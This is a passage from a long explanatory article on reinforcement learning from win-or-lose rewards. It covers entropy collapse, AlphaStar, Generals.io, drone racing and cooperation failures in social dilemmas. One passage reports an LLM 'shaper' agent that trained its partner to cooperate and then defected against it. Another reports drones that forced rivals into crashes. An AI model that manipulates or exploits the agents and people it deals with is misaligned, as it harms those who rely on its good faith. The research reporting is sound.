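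A common precaution is to add an *entropy bonus*, $\tau\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, to the reward, where $\tau$ sets its strength. For a single choice, Mei and colleagues show that the best policy makes each option's probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. If the agent only had to choose between the rush and the plan, with $\tau = 0.1$ it would pick the plan 88% of the time and the rush 12%. The bonus keeps both strategies in use and, as Mei and colleagues prove, can make learning much faster. However, the agent wins less often than it could for as long as the bonus stays on.

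An entropy bonus won't reliably find the plan. Even if it restored completely random play, the agent would come across the plan only once in 16.8 million games. Mei and colleagues also note that this kind of exploration ignores what the agent is uncertain about. It encourages two equally unlikely moves by the same amount, even when one is a bad move the agent has tried a thousand times and the other is a move it has never tried.

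Small losses of randomness compound over a long task. *EPO* (2025), which trains language models to act over many turns, offers the rule of thumb that if each step keeps a fraction $c$ of its randomness, whole attempts of $T$ steps keep $c^T$ of their variety. With $c = 0.9$, an agent keeps 28% of its variety over 12 steps and about 0.003% over 100.

Recent training runs with language models show the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that many policy-gradient algorithms routinely reduce entropy. Models they trained with methods that preserve entropy performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks.

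*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, diagnoses "premature entropy collapse", as opposed to healthy convergence, only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. The researchers then return to an earlier version of the model and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use the stronger bonus from the start because early training already has plenty of exploration, and more randomness can stop the agent from building on a success it has just found.

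Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble lies deeper than a lack of exploration. For a reward that comes only at the end, they write the relative growth of two outcomes $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ is how far its reward exceeds the average. Of two equally good outcomes, the more common one grows faster, which makes it more common still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that entropy bonuses only delay it. This is too strong for a bonus of fixed strength, since Mei and colleagues' formula gives equally good options equal probabilities. In practice, however, a bonus may be too weak. On a grid with four equally good regions, two existing methods ended up in one of them despite having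 an entropy bonus.

To fix this, they divide each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs, and with this change the agent reached all four regions. The resulting policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their reward. In the running example, it would play the plan 56% of the time and the rush 44%, so it would keep using both but win fewer games than if it always played the plan. The change also doesn't help the agent find a plan it has never tried.

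### Deceptive games

Some researchers have built games to provoke this kind of failure. In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested A2C, a standard policy-gradient agent, on four "deceptive games", in which the rewards lead away from the best policy. They trained it five times on each game or level, for five million frames each time. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which had no prior training but could simulate the game and had 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

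In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a path with a few coins nearby and a path with more coins further away, and can't switch afterwards. In Flower, a flower's value grows from 0 to 10 points if the player leaves it alone. In Invest, the player can pay points to three bankers, who return a larger sum later. In WaferThinMints, each mint is worth a point until the player is full, after which eating another loses the player 20 points and ends the game.

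| Game | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, small | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, medium | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, large | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Flower | 229 | 605 | 7 |
| Invest | 70 | 190 | 1 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |

DeceptiCoins most closely resembles the choice between a rush and a plan. Its levels offer the same choice between nearby coins and a better reward, and only the distance to the better reward grows. A2C found the better path on the small level, took several times longer to find it on the medium one, and settled for the nearby coins on the large one.

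In Flower, A2C's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then dropped as it got faster, because it was picking them before they could grow. To recover, it would have had to slow down and collect less reward for a while.

In Invest, an A2C agent abandoned good moves that it had first made by accident. It initially wandered into all three bankers and scored fairly well, but then learned to avoid them, because it lost points as soon as it paid a banker and got the return only 30 to 90 time steps later. Later it rediscovered the banker with the shortest delay. In all five runs, it paid this banker, ran to a far corner, waited there for the money and ran back, although the corner had no effect on the payment. The researchers think that the agent was there by chance when an early payment arrived, and they compare its behavior to the "superstitions" of pigeons fed at regular intervals.

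These games give frequent rewards, so they don't test learning from a win-or-lose reward alone. But the results show that a learner can settle on an early success when a better policy is available. The study tested only one learning algorithm, with default settings, and the agent was still learning WaferThinMints when training ended. Bontrager and colleagues note that newer methods might solve the games.

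### What self-play adds

In self-play, win rates change as the agent learns. Early on, the opponent is a copy of the agent that plays almost at random and can't defend itself, so a rush may win far more than the 70% of games it would win against a competent player. A weak opponent doesn't raise the plan's win rate as much, because the agent can't carry out the plan yet.

Once the agent rushes in most games, its opponents do too, so it learns how other strategies do against a rush but little about how they would do against anything else. Schaul and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen in a population of agents, where the one that learns fastest at first may take over and make the population less varied.

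Self-play can also get rid of a rush. If both players rush, each wins half the time on average, so a defence that beats the rush earns more. If that defence takes only a few right choices, the agent will probably find it. Training may then cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with the agent forgetting how to beat a strategy once its opponents stop using it.

### AlphaStar

The best-documented case is AlphaStar, an agent DeepMind built for StarCraft II. In this video game, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. A player can invest in a large economy or attack early with a few units.

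DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes the first version of AlphaStar. Its agents learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing one another in a "league" that kept old versions as opponents. Early in training, the agents favoured "cheesy" strategies, such as very quick rushes with Photon Cannons (gun towers) or Dark Templars (invisible fighters). As agents learned to counter these risky attacks, other strategies replaced them, such as building more workers for a stronger economy. This version beat each of two professional players 5–0.

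In a second post, published in October 2019, DeepMind described how the learning could have gone wrong. Simple reinforcement learning concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. The agent then practises the others less, so they look less and less effective, and it abandons them for one dominant strategy. DeepMind calls this a "vicious cycle". *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it builds aircraft and uses them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

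This is the problem with option B again, on a much larger scale, as AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Discounting did not cause the problem, since Vinyals and colleagues applied no discount to their reward of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. They did not rely on that reward alone, and addressed the problem in two ways.

One remedy was to use human games. Each agent began by imitating 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty when its choices strayed from those of the policy it had learned by imitation. The main agents also sometimes received extra rewards for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings. This kept the agents practising strategies they would otherwise have dropped.

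The other was to change the opponents. The *main agents* had to beat every other agent, and they played mostly against the opponents they found hardest. One weighting was $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the chance of beating a given opponent. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time gets 49 times the weight of one that it beats 90% of the time. *Main exploiters* were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and *league exploiters* were trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Both kinds of exploiter were periodically reset to the imitating policy. An exploiter could win with a single crude trick, and the main agents then had to learn to stop it.

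After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions on one map with one type of army. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
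| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| + penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| + rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which rated 418. Starting by imitating human players helped enormously, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. A penalty for straying from human play added another 380. This fits DeepMind's account, in which an agent that starts with many strategies loses them unless something keeps them in use. The ratings can't prove that account, because human games also teach basic skills and every version had the same limited amount of training.

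The exploiters added 284 points and made the league as a whole much harder to exploit. The ratings barely reflected forgetting. An agent trained only against its current self reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also played past versions. But the first agent won only 46% of games on average against its toughest past version, while the second won 71% against its own.

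## Do win-or-lose rewards always produce crude play?

No. AlphaStar needed human games and a league of opponents to avoid settling on a rush, but other agents have learned to play very well from wins and losses alone. The most useful example is the strategy game Generals.io, because mostly the same researchers trained agents on a win-or-lose reward twice, with opposite results. The first agent became aggressive and easy to exploit, and the second became the strongest player on the game's public ladder.

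### Generals.io

In the one-on-one version of Generals.io, each player starts on a grid with a single base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. A general produces one army unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. A player can use 40 to 50 units to capture a neutral castle, which then produces units as fast as a general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard showing each side's total land and army.

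A player who spends 45 units on a castle needs 90 turns to earn them back and is weaker in the meantime. The player can instead skip the castles, gather one large army and march on the enemy. This choice is much like the one between the rush and the patient plan.

### An agent that attacked too much

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network on 16,320 recorded games to imitate strong human players. They then improved it by self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent quickly became aggressive. It usually just gathered its army and attacked, and experienced players who defended well could fend it off.

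To correct this, they added reward shaping based on a score, $\phi(s)$, for how far ahead the agent is. The score is a weighted sum of three parts, with a weight of 0.4 for castles and 0.3 each for land and army. Each part compares the two players' holdings of one resource, $x$:

$$\phi_x(s) = \frac{\log\bigl(x_{\text{agent}}(s)/x_{\text{enemy}}(s)\bigr)}{\log(\text{max ratio})}$$

Each part of $\phi$ is 0 when the players are even and 1 when the agent leads by the maximum ratio. After each move from state $s$ to $s'$, the agent received an extra reward of $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, so it gained reward by pulling ahead and lost reward by falling behind. If the maximum ratio were 1.6 and γ were 1, going from equal armies to a 20% lead in army size would earn about 0.12. That is much less than the reward of 1 for a win, but it can arrive hundreds of turns earlier.

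With shaping, the agent built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. It beat the unshaped agent in 71.9% of 2,000 games. Against the agent that had only imitated humans, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped one 68.8%. The unshaped agent's aggressive style was therefore only a small disadvantage against an opponent that was easy to exploit, but a large one against a better opponent.

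Shaping of this kind does not change which policies are optimal, so the difference in the two agents' play must have come from the learning process.

Straka and Schmid then trained the shaped agent against a pool of its three most recent versions. The resulting agent ranked among the top 25 players on the one-on-one ladder but won only about 10% of its games against the top five.

### Superhuman play from wins and losses

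*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) dropped the human games, the reward shaping and the pool of past opponents. The agent began with random play and trained only against its current self. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, so the agent had no reason to prefer a fast win. Its training games averaged about 730 turns.

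The researchers entered the finished agent on the public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time. It beat the other top-rated human 32–18 and the 2025 agent 22–1, and the one loss was due to a connection failure.

The long series against Mithraaaa is good evidence that the agent doesn't depend on a crude trick. The agent did not learn between games, so Mithraaaa, an expert, had 256 chances to find a counter and still lost about three games in four. But Straka and colleagues measured strength rather than style, so their results don't show how often the agent attacks early.

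### Starting close to the enemy

In a full-size game, the generals start at least 17 steps apart. An agent that moves at random rarely captures the enemy's general from that distance, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, then increased the distance to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The agent moved on to the next distance once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent making random moves.

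In the running example, random play completes the twelve-choice patient plan once in 16.8 million games. With an easier start, nine choices into the plan, the agent has only three left to make and completes the plan once in 64 games. After the agent learns those three, the designer can start it one choice earlier, where it has a one-in-four chance of guessing the new choice. Repeating this step lets the agent learn the whole plan without having to find it all by luck.

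*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed this method for robots as an alternative to shaping. One task was to place a ring on a peg. A reward for moving the ring closer to the bottom of the peg teaches the robot to put the ring down beside the peg, because lifting it over the top requires moving it further away first. The method keeps the sparse reward and needs only one example of the finished task. The robot makes short random movements from that state to generate nearby starting points, then trains from those where it succeeds sometimes but not always. As it improves, the starting points spread further from the finished state.

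Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested easier starts on six navigation and robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. Easier starts improved learning in all six, including three that agents failed to learn from the normal start with the same amount of training. In one of those three, a robot arm had to lift an object to a point in mid-air, and its typical success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

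The method requires a simulator that can begin an episode from a chosen state, which is hard to do with a physical robot. The pace at which the starting states move towards the normal start also matters. When Aphale and Singh mixed easy and hard versions of a task and moved the starting states of both on the same schedule, the agent learned only the easy ones.

The first stages of the Generals.io curriculum probably taught the agent something like a rush, because the generals started a few steps apart and there was little time to do anything except attack. The curriculum explains how the agent started winning, but something else must have kept it from staying with its first successful strategy.

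### Avoiding a narrow strategy

The entropy bonus may help explain the result. Straka and colleagues added it to stop the policy from collapsing onto narrow strategies, and gradually reduced its weight from 0.05 to about 0.006. They compared three schedules for the bonus and the learning rate, which produced agents of similar strength. But all of these runs included the bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

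*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) gives a partial answer from an experiment with the card game Big 2. A policy trained without an entropy bonus became steadily less random. A moderate bonus (weight 0.05) produced the best player, and too strong a bonus made play worse. Because players in Big 2 can't see one another's cards, some randomness may also be useful in itself by making a player harder to predict.

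The other candidate is parameter averaging. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Instead of entering the latest network on the ladder, Straka and colleagues used a running average:

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of parameters after training round $t$ and $\bar\theta_t$ is their average, which mostly reflects the last thousand rounds. The researchers suspect that the average retains some of the skills an agent forgets during self-play. They didn't test that explanation directly, but from round 4,000 onwards the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by 65 Elo on average, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. The lead had shrunk to 32 Elo by round 39,000.

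Other studies suggest that self-play can work without a league like AlphaStar's. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared methods over 7,000 training runs in five games with hidden information. It measured each agent's exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against it. Specialized methods from game theory, including some that build up a population of strategies, did no better than ordinary policy gradients.

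Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, provides a larger example. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that learned Stratego from scratch by shifting probability towards decisions that led to wins. Straka and colleagues describe its play as superhuman, and training it cost only a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos also searches possible continuations before it moves, so its strength comes only partly from the learned policy.

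### What changed besides the reward?

It would be easy to conclude from the two Generals.io papers that a win-or-lose reward works if the agent trains for long enough. But the researchers changed several things at once:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss |
| Starting policy | Imitates human players | Random |
| Training opponents | Three most recent versions | Current self |
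| Distance between generals | At least 15 steps | 2–6 steps, widening to 17–28 |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU | Four H200 GPUs |
| Training time | 36 hours | 7 days |

The table describes the final 2025 agent. The aggressive version had neither the shaping nor the pool of opponents, so its reward and opponents resembled those of the 2026 agent. Its starting policy may have mattered, because an agent that begins by imitating humans has different strategies to improve than one that begins by playing randomly.

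The 2026 agent also had far more training. It used 672 GPU-hours, about 19 times as many as the 2025 agent, and a much faster simulator. By the round that produced the finished agent, it had trained on about 40 billion turns. At the speed Straka and Schmid reported for their simulator on an ordinary processor, the 2025 agent's 36 hours would provide about 450 million turns. This comparison is rough because their actual training speed may have been different.

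To isolate the effect of the reward, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents with the same settings, four with shaping and four without. The shaping rewarded leads in land and army but not in castles. After 24 hours on one GPU each, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo on average. After 48 hours, they led by about 90 Elo and won 65% of direct games.

Results varied around the average. Straka and colleagues paired the runs by random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. After 48 hours, the unshaped agent had caught up in two pairs but still trailed by 152 and 219 Elo in the other two. They expect the gap to keep shrinking, and their final agent trained on about ten times as much experience as the agents in these runs. However, they didn't train a shaped agent for that long, so a shaped one might have ended up stronger still.

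The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both, shaping helped when training lasted one or two days on one GPU. The 2026 agent shows that shaping isn't necessary for excellent play, but not how much of the improvement came from longer training and how much from the curriculum, the network or the averaging.

### Dota 2 without the extra rewards

Training also slowed when OpenAI rewarded its one-on-one Dota 2 bot based only on whether it won or lost, without the usual extra rewards for things like kills. In this experiment, described in 2018, training took about ten times as long and stalled for a while in the middle. The agent reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale that, like Elo, estimates skill from results. That was about the level of a semi-professional player, while OpenAI's best one-on-one bot reached 90. With only one run, we can't tell whether more training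 would have closed the gap.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a later experiment with teams of five. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with 100 for a bot that followed hand-written rules. These figures aren't comparable with those for the one-on-one bots because the researchers set the scale separately. The agents learned much more slowly than those with the full reward. They played less effectively early in a game but learned to coordinate their fights near its end.

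Credit assignment is a more likely cause of that weakness than discounting, because a great deal happens between an opening move and the result. Discounting explains only part of it, since the researchers raised γ to 0.99996 for this run, so a win 20,000 steps away kept about 45% of its value.

### Drone racing

In the examples so far, extra rewards sped up learning. In a study of drone racing, they made the final policy worse. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small drones in simulation to fly through a series of gates. They compared four training methods:

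| | Trained alone | Trained against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Progress towards the next gate | Progress, plus overtaking |
| Sparse reward | Passing gates and finishing laps | Passing gates and finishing laps, with more for being ahead |

The sparse reward covered more than winning or losing. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for sharp turns. But the reward didn't specify a path between gates.

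The researchers raced the four kinds of drone against one another in simulation on two tracks, with and without obstacles. Each pairing ran 50 three-lap races per track layout. Drones trained against a rival with the sparse reward won 91% of their races on average. On the tracks without obstacles, which suited the dense reward best, they beat drones trained alone with the dense progress reward in 100% of races on one track and 84% on the other.

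On courses with obstacles, the drones trained only on the progress reward didn't complete a single lap. To get around the obstacles, a drone had to move away from the next gate, and the reward penalized that movement. This is the same problem as with the ring and the peg.

The sparse reward was not enough by itself. When drones trained alone, those given the sparse reward took 11% to 13% longer per lap than those given the progress reward on the tracks without obstacles, and they never completed a three-lap run on the harder obstacle track. A rival adds another incentive to fly fast, since each gate is worth half as much to the drone behind, and a drone has to keep improving as its rival does.

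By competing, the drones also learned tactics that the researchers had not rewarded directly, including overtaking, blocking, and adjusting their risks to the state of the race. On the harder track, the winning policy reached 9.9 metres per second against an active rival but only 8.7 after the rival had crashed, when it had less to gain from risky flying.

The results on physical drones were less decisive, partly because each pairing raced only three times. On the simpler track, the competitively trained drone had the same average win rate as the one trained alone on progress, although it did better when the two raced each other. It drew all three races against the drone trained on progress and overtaking, crashing each time, twice when it had a clear lead. That opponent flew badly and lost to the others, but it behaved unlike anything the competitively trained drone had met in training.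 Self-play can therefore remove one crude strategy without preparing an agent for an unfamiliar opponent.

### Better play and other people's interests

In Generals.io, Stratego and one-on-one Dota 2, winning is the only aim. A crude strategy loses to good opponents, so training on a win-or-lose reward can lead the agent to abandon it once it finds a better one. Indifference to others loses games only if the others can retaliate or withhold help. When they can't, more training on the same reward doesn't discourage it.

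In one real drone race, the leader defended a narrow lead by flying wide into a gate, which forced its rival to the outside and into the gate's frame. The reward penalized a drone for its own crashes but not for its rival's. A drone even benefited when its rival crashed, because it could then collect all the remaining rewards for being ahead. Blocking is skilful racing, but this reward gives a drone no reason to leave its rival room.

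Generals.io could provide a better test, since people also play it in teams and in free-for-all games, where a player who captures a general takes the loser's land and half their army. The 2026 simulator supports both formats, but Straka and colleagues trained agents only for one-on-one games.

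## Why do self-interested learners fail to cooperate?

In a two-player contest, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so they gain nothing by cooperating. In other settings, agents often do benefit from cooperating. For example, two drivers at a junction can both get through quickly or both get stuck. When each learner is rewarded only for its own result, both can learn well and still end up worse off than they needed to be.

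Self-interested learners sometimes settle on a worse outcome and never reach a better one that they would have kept to. In other cases, the better outcome would be unstable because each agent could gain by abandoning it.

### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter does. (The Stag Hunt in the earlier table paid two hare hunters only 1 each, which makes hare less attractive.)

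Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare sees their reward drop from 4 to 3. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium when both hunters do it, since one who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, the expected reward is $4p$ for stag and 3 for hare, so stag is better only when $p$ is above 3/4.

Suppose two learners start by choosing at random. Each finds that stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so each hunts hare a little more often. Once the partner hunts stag only 40% of the time, stag earns 1.6 on average, and hare's advantage grows. The learners end up with 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by both hunting stag. Neither made an error, because hare was the better reply to what its partner was doing.

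Most other starting points also lead to hare. If each learner's initial probability of hunting stag is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both start above 3/4 in one case out of 16 and learn to hunt stag. Both start below 3/4 in nine cases out of 16 and learn to hunt hare. In the other six, one learner becomes more likely to hunt stag while its partner becomes less likely, and the result depends on which changes faster. If both follow the softmax policy gradient with exact rewards, about 80% of all starting points lead to hare.

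With the letters used earlier for the payoffs of a social dilemma, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

Here $P-S$ is what a hunter loses by hunting stag alone, and $R-T$ is what it gains by joining a partner who is hunting stag. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the threshold falls to 1/2 and random starts split evenly between the two outcomes. When the threshold is above 1/2, game theorists call hare the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) uses risk dominance to explain why learners can settle on the worse equilibrium. In its account, the outcome depends on how much an agent loses when its partner deviates.

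A learner's attitude to risk can move the threshold. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) calculates that a risk-seeking learning rule lowers the threshold in one Stag Hunt from 70% to 58%. In a longer version of the game, used in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), less risk-averse pairs hunted stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. But caution did help protect against unreliable partners. When the researchers made a partner erratic, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

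Learners can also switch from hare to stag by luck. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that agents updating from small batches of experience sometimes see enough successful stag hunts to switch. The chance of this falls exponentially as the batch grows. Over a long run with little exploration, these learners spend more of their time hunting stag than hare if $R+S > T+P$. In the game above, $4+0$ is less than $3+3$, so they spend more of their time hunting hare.

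### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A learner in the Stag Hunt would hunt stag if it had a reliable partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the dominant strategy, so a learner gets a higher reward by defecting however often its partner cooperates. Even two learners that start out cooperating 99% of the time drift towards mutual defection, where each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

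Geng and colleagues found an exception in the *donation game*, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can give up $c$ of its own reward to give its partner a larger benefit $b$. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent's action is the best reply to the other's. Yet ε-greedy learners that begin with optimistic estimates can keep cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate is too low ($\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{c/b}$). They would still earn more reward by defecting, and they discover this if they explore enough.

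Paying both agents their combined total would change both games, as a later section explains, but the learners here receive only their own payoffs.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In these small games, cooperating is a single move. In most real situations, an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, and cooperating may be much harder or easier to learn than defecting. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind designed two games to study this.

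One was Gathering, the apple-collecting game described earlier, in which agents attacked more when apples were scarce and needed two hits with the beam to remove a rival. To see what kind of dilemma this was, the researchers played peaceful agents trained with plenty of apples and aggressive agents trained with few against each other. When the results met the definition of a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. An aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one would have against either kind of opponent. It could take the apples for itself when its opponent was peaceful, and two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples.

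In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are that close. A wolf can hunt alone. The two can also cooperate, either by meeting first and hunting together or by having one wait beside the prey until the other arrives. Wolves learned to hunt together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or increased the distance within which wolves receive the reward.

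Leibo and colleagues then varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, so the effect of capacity on cooperation depended on the game. The researchers argue that extra capacity helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully with almost no attention to its rival, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

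The effect of patience was more surprising. Agents with a higher discount factor (γ) defected more in both games, although raising γ can stop an agent from rushing, as in the example of the rush and the patient plan. In Gathering, they probably defected more because tagging gives no immediate reward and brings in extra apples only later, so tagging is worthwhile only to an agent that values future rewards.

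Gathering also shows that a reward can be selfish without being sparse. An agent gets a reward for every apple it collects, so it has plenty of feedback, but it still learns to attack. Its reward doesn't account for the rival's apples. Replacing a win-or-lose reward with frequent rewards for the agent's own gains would make learning easier without removing the motive to attack.

These were small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units in the standard version. DeepMind's blog post about the work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, compares the trained agents to the rational agent of economics. Leibo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper and apply their model only to cooperation that arises from habit rather than deliberation.

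### Newer tests of the Stag Hunt

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) put the Stag Hunt on a 5×5 grid with two agents, a stag and two plants. Agents that reached the stag together got 25 each. An agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. These payoffs strongly favour hunting, and the formula gives a threshold of only about 12%.

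The researchers made eight versions by fixing or randomizing where the agents started, where the stag started and how it moved, and trained agents five times in each. In five versions, the pairs hunted together almost every time. In the other three, they earned a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50, which is the reward for two plants. The stag moved at random in all three, instead of heading for the nearest agent, but the pairs in a fourth version with a randomly moving stag did learn to hunt together.

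The 12% threshold alone can't explain those failures. Even when both agents set out to hunt, they have to arrive at the same moment, which rarely happens early in training. A failed attempt reduces an agent's reward by 1, while a plant reliably adds 2, so the agents learn to forage before they learn to hunt. This is the search problem from the single-agent case, made worse because two learners have to acquire the skill together.

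Language models can fail to cooperate in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, each to maximize its own payoff over 20 rounds. The instructions listed the payoffs, and each agent also saw both players' previous moves. Nine out of ten Stag Hunt runs ended with both agents hunting hare. The average payoff across all ten runs was 1.30, compared with 4 for hunting stag together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every such pair ended up defecting.

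The agents didn't discount later rounds, so impatience wasn't the cause. The payoffs matched the earlier table, with a threshold of 50%, so evenly spread starting points should have produced stag about half the time. The model's initial tendencies, or the way training changed them, must have mattered too. The experiment tested one small model that could answer only with a single letter, and agents able to talk might have coordinated better. Later sections cover larger language models, including ones trained to win customers or votes.

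Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one agent in each pair with a "shaper", which updated its policy only after its partner had gone through several rounds of learning. This let the shaper learn how its behaviour affected what its partner learned. In the Stag Hunt, both agents now hunted stag and earned about 3.96 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper also averaged 3.96, but its partner got 0.10, because the shaper had taught it to cooperate and then defected against it. Influencing a partner led to mutual cooperation only when the shaper's best outcome was also good for its partner.

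Self-interested learners don't always settle on hare. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tested several algorithms on a Stag Hunt that also had a threshold of 50%. Three reached stag in all 30 runs, and the others did so inconsistently. The learning method can evidently determine the outcome when the payoffs don't strongly favour either side.

### So Long Sucker

With more than two players, even a win-or-lose game gives agents reasons to cooperate for a while. Four game theorists, including John Nash, invented So Long Sucker to show this. Four players place coloured chips on piles and capture piles from one another, and a player who runs out of chips may be eliminated. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so every alliance has to end in betrayal.

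The game So Long Sucker looks like an ideal test of whether rewarding agents only for winning teaches them to betray their partners. In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) trained agents to play it with three variants of Q-learning. The agents averaged between 102 and 108 out of about 200 possible points, compared with −9 for random play. They still made some illegal moves after thousands of games, and Sharan and Adak describe them as often acting "reactively rather than strategically".

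We can learn very little about betrayal from this experiment, and it offers no evidence that sparse rewards make agents treacherous. The researchers removed negotiation from the game, so the agents couldn't make promises to break. The training reward they describe gave up to 5 points for a legal move, with later moves earning less, and deducted 5 for an illegal one. A high score therefore shows that an agent has learned the rules, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent wins or how it treats an ally. All four players also shared one network. Other researchers can still use this version of the game.

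### When the same agents meet again

Selfish rewards can sustain cooperation if defecting now costs an agent something later. Suppose two agents play the donation game repeatedly and both follow a rule known as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift: cooperate if both players made the same move last time, and defect otherwise. An agent that defects once saves the cost $c$. In the next round both defect, so it misses out on the $b-c$ that mutual cooperation would have earned. Then both return to cooperating. Defection doesn't pay if

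$$\gamma(b-c) > c \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

Geng and colleagues derive this condition for learning agents. If helping lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, γ must be above 1/2. Patience favours cooperation here because the partner responds to what the agent did. In Gathering, patience had the opposite effect because the delayed consequence of an attack mostly benefited the attacker.

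The condition guarantees only that cooperation will last once the agents have learned it. Permanent defection is also stable, because neither agent gains by cooperating with a partner that always defects. Repetition therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is the better of two stable outcomes but the learners may never reach it.

### Changing partners

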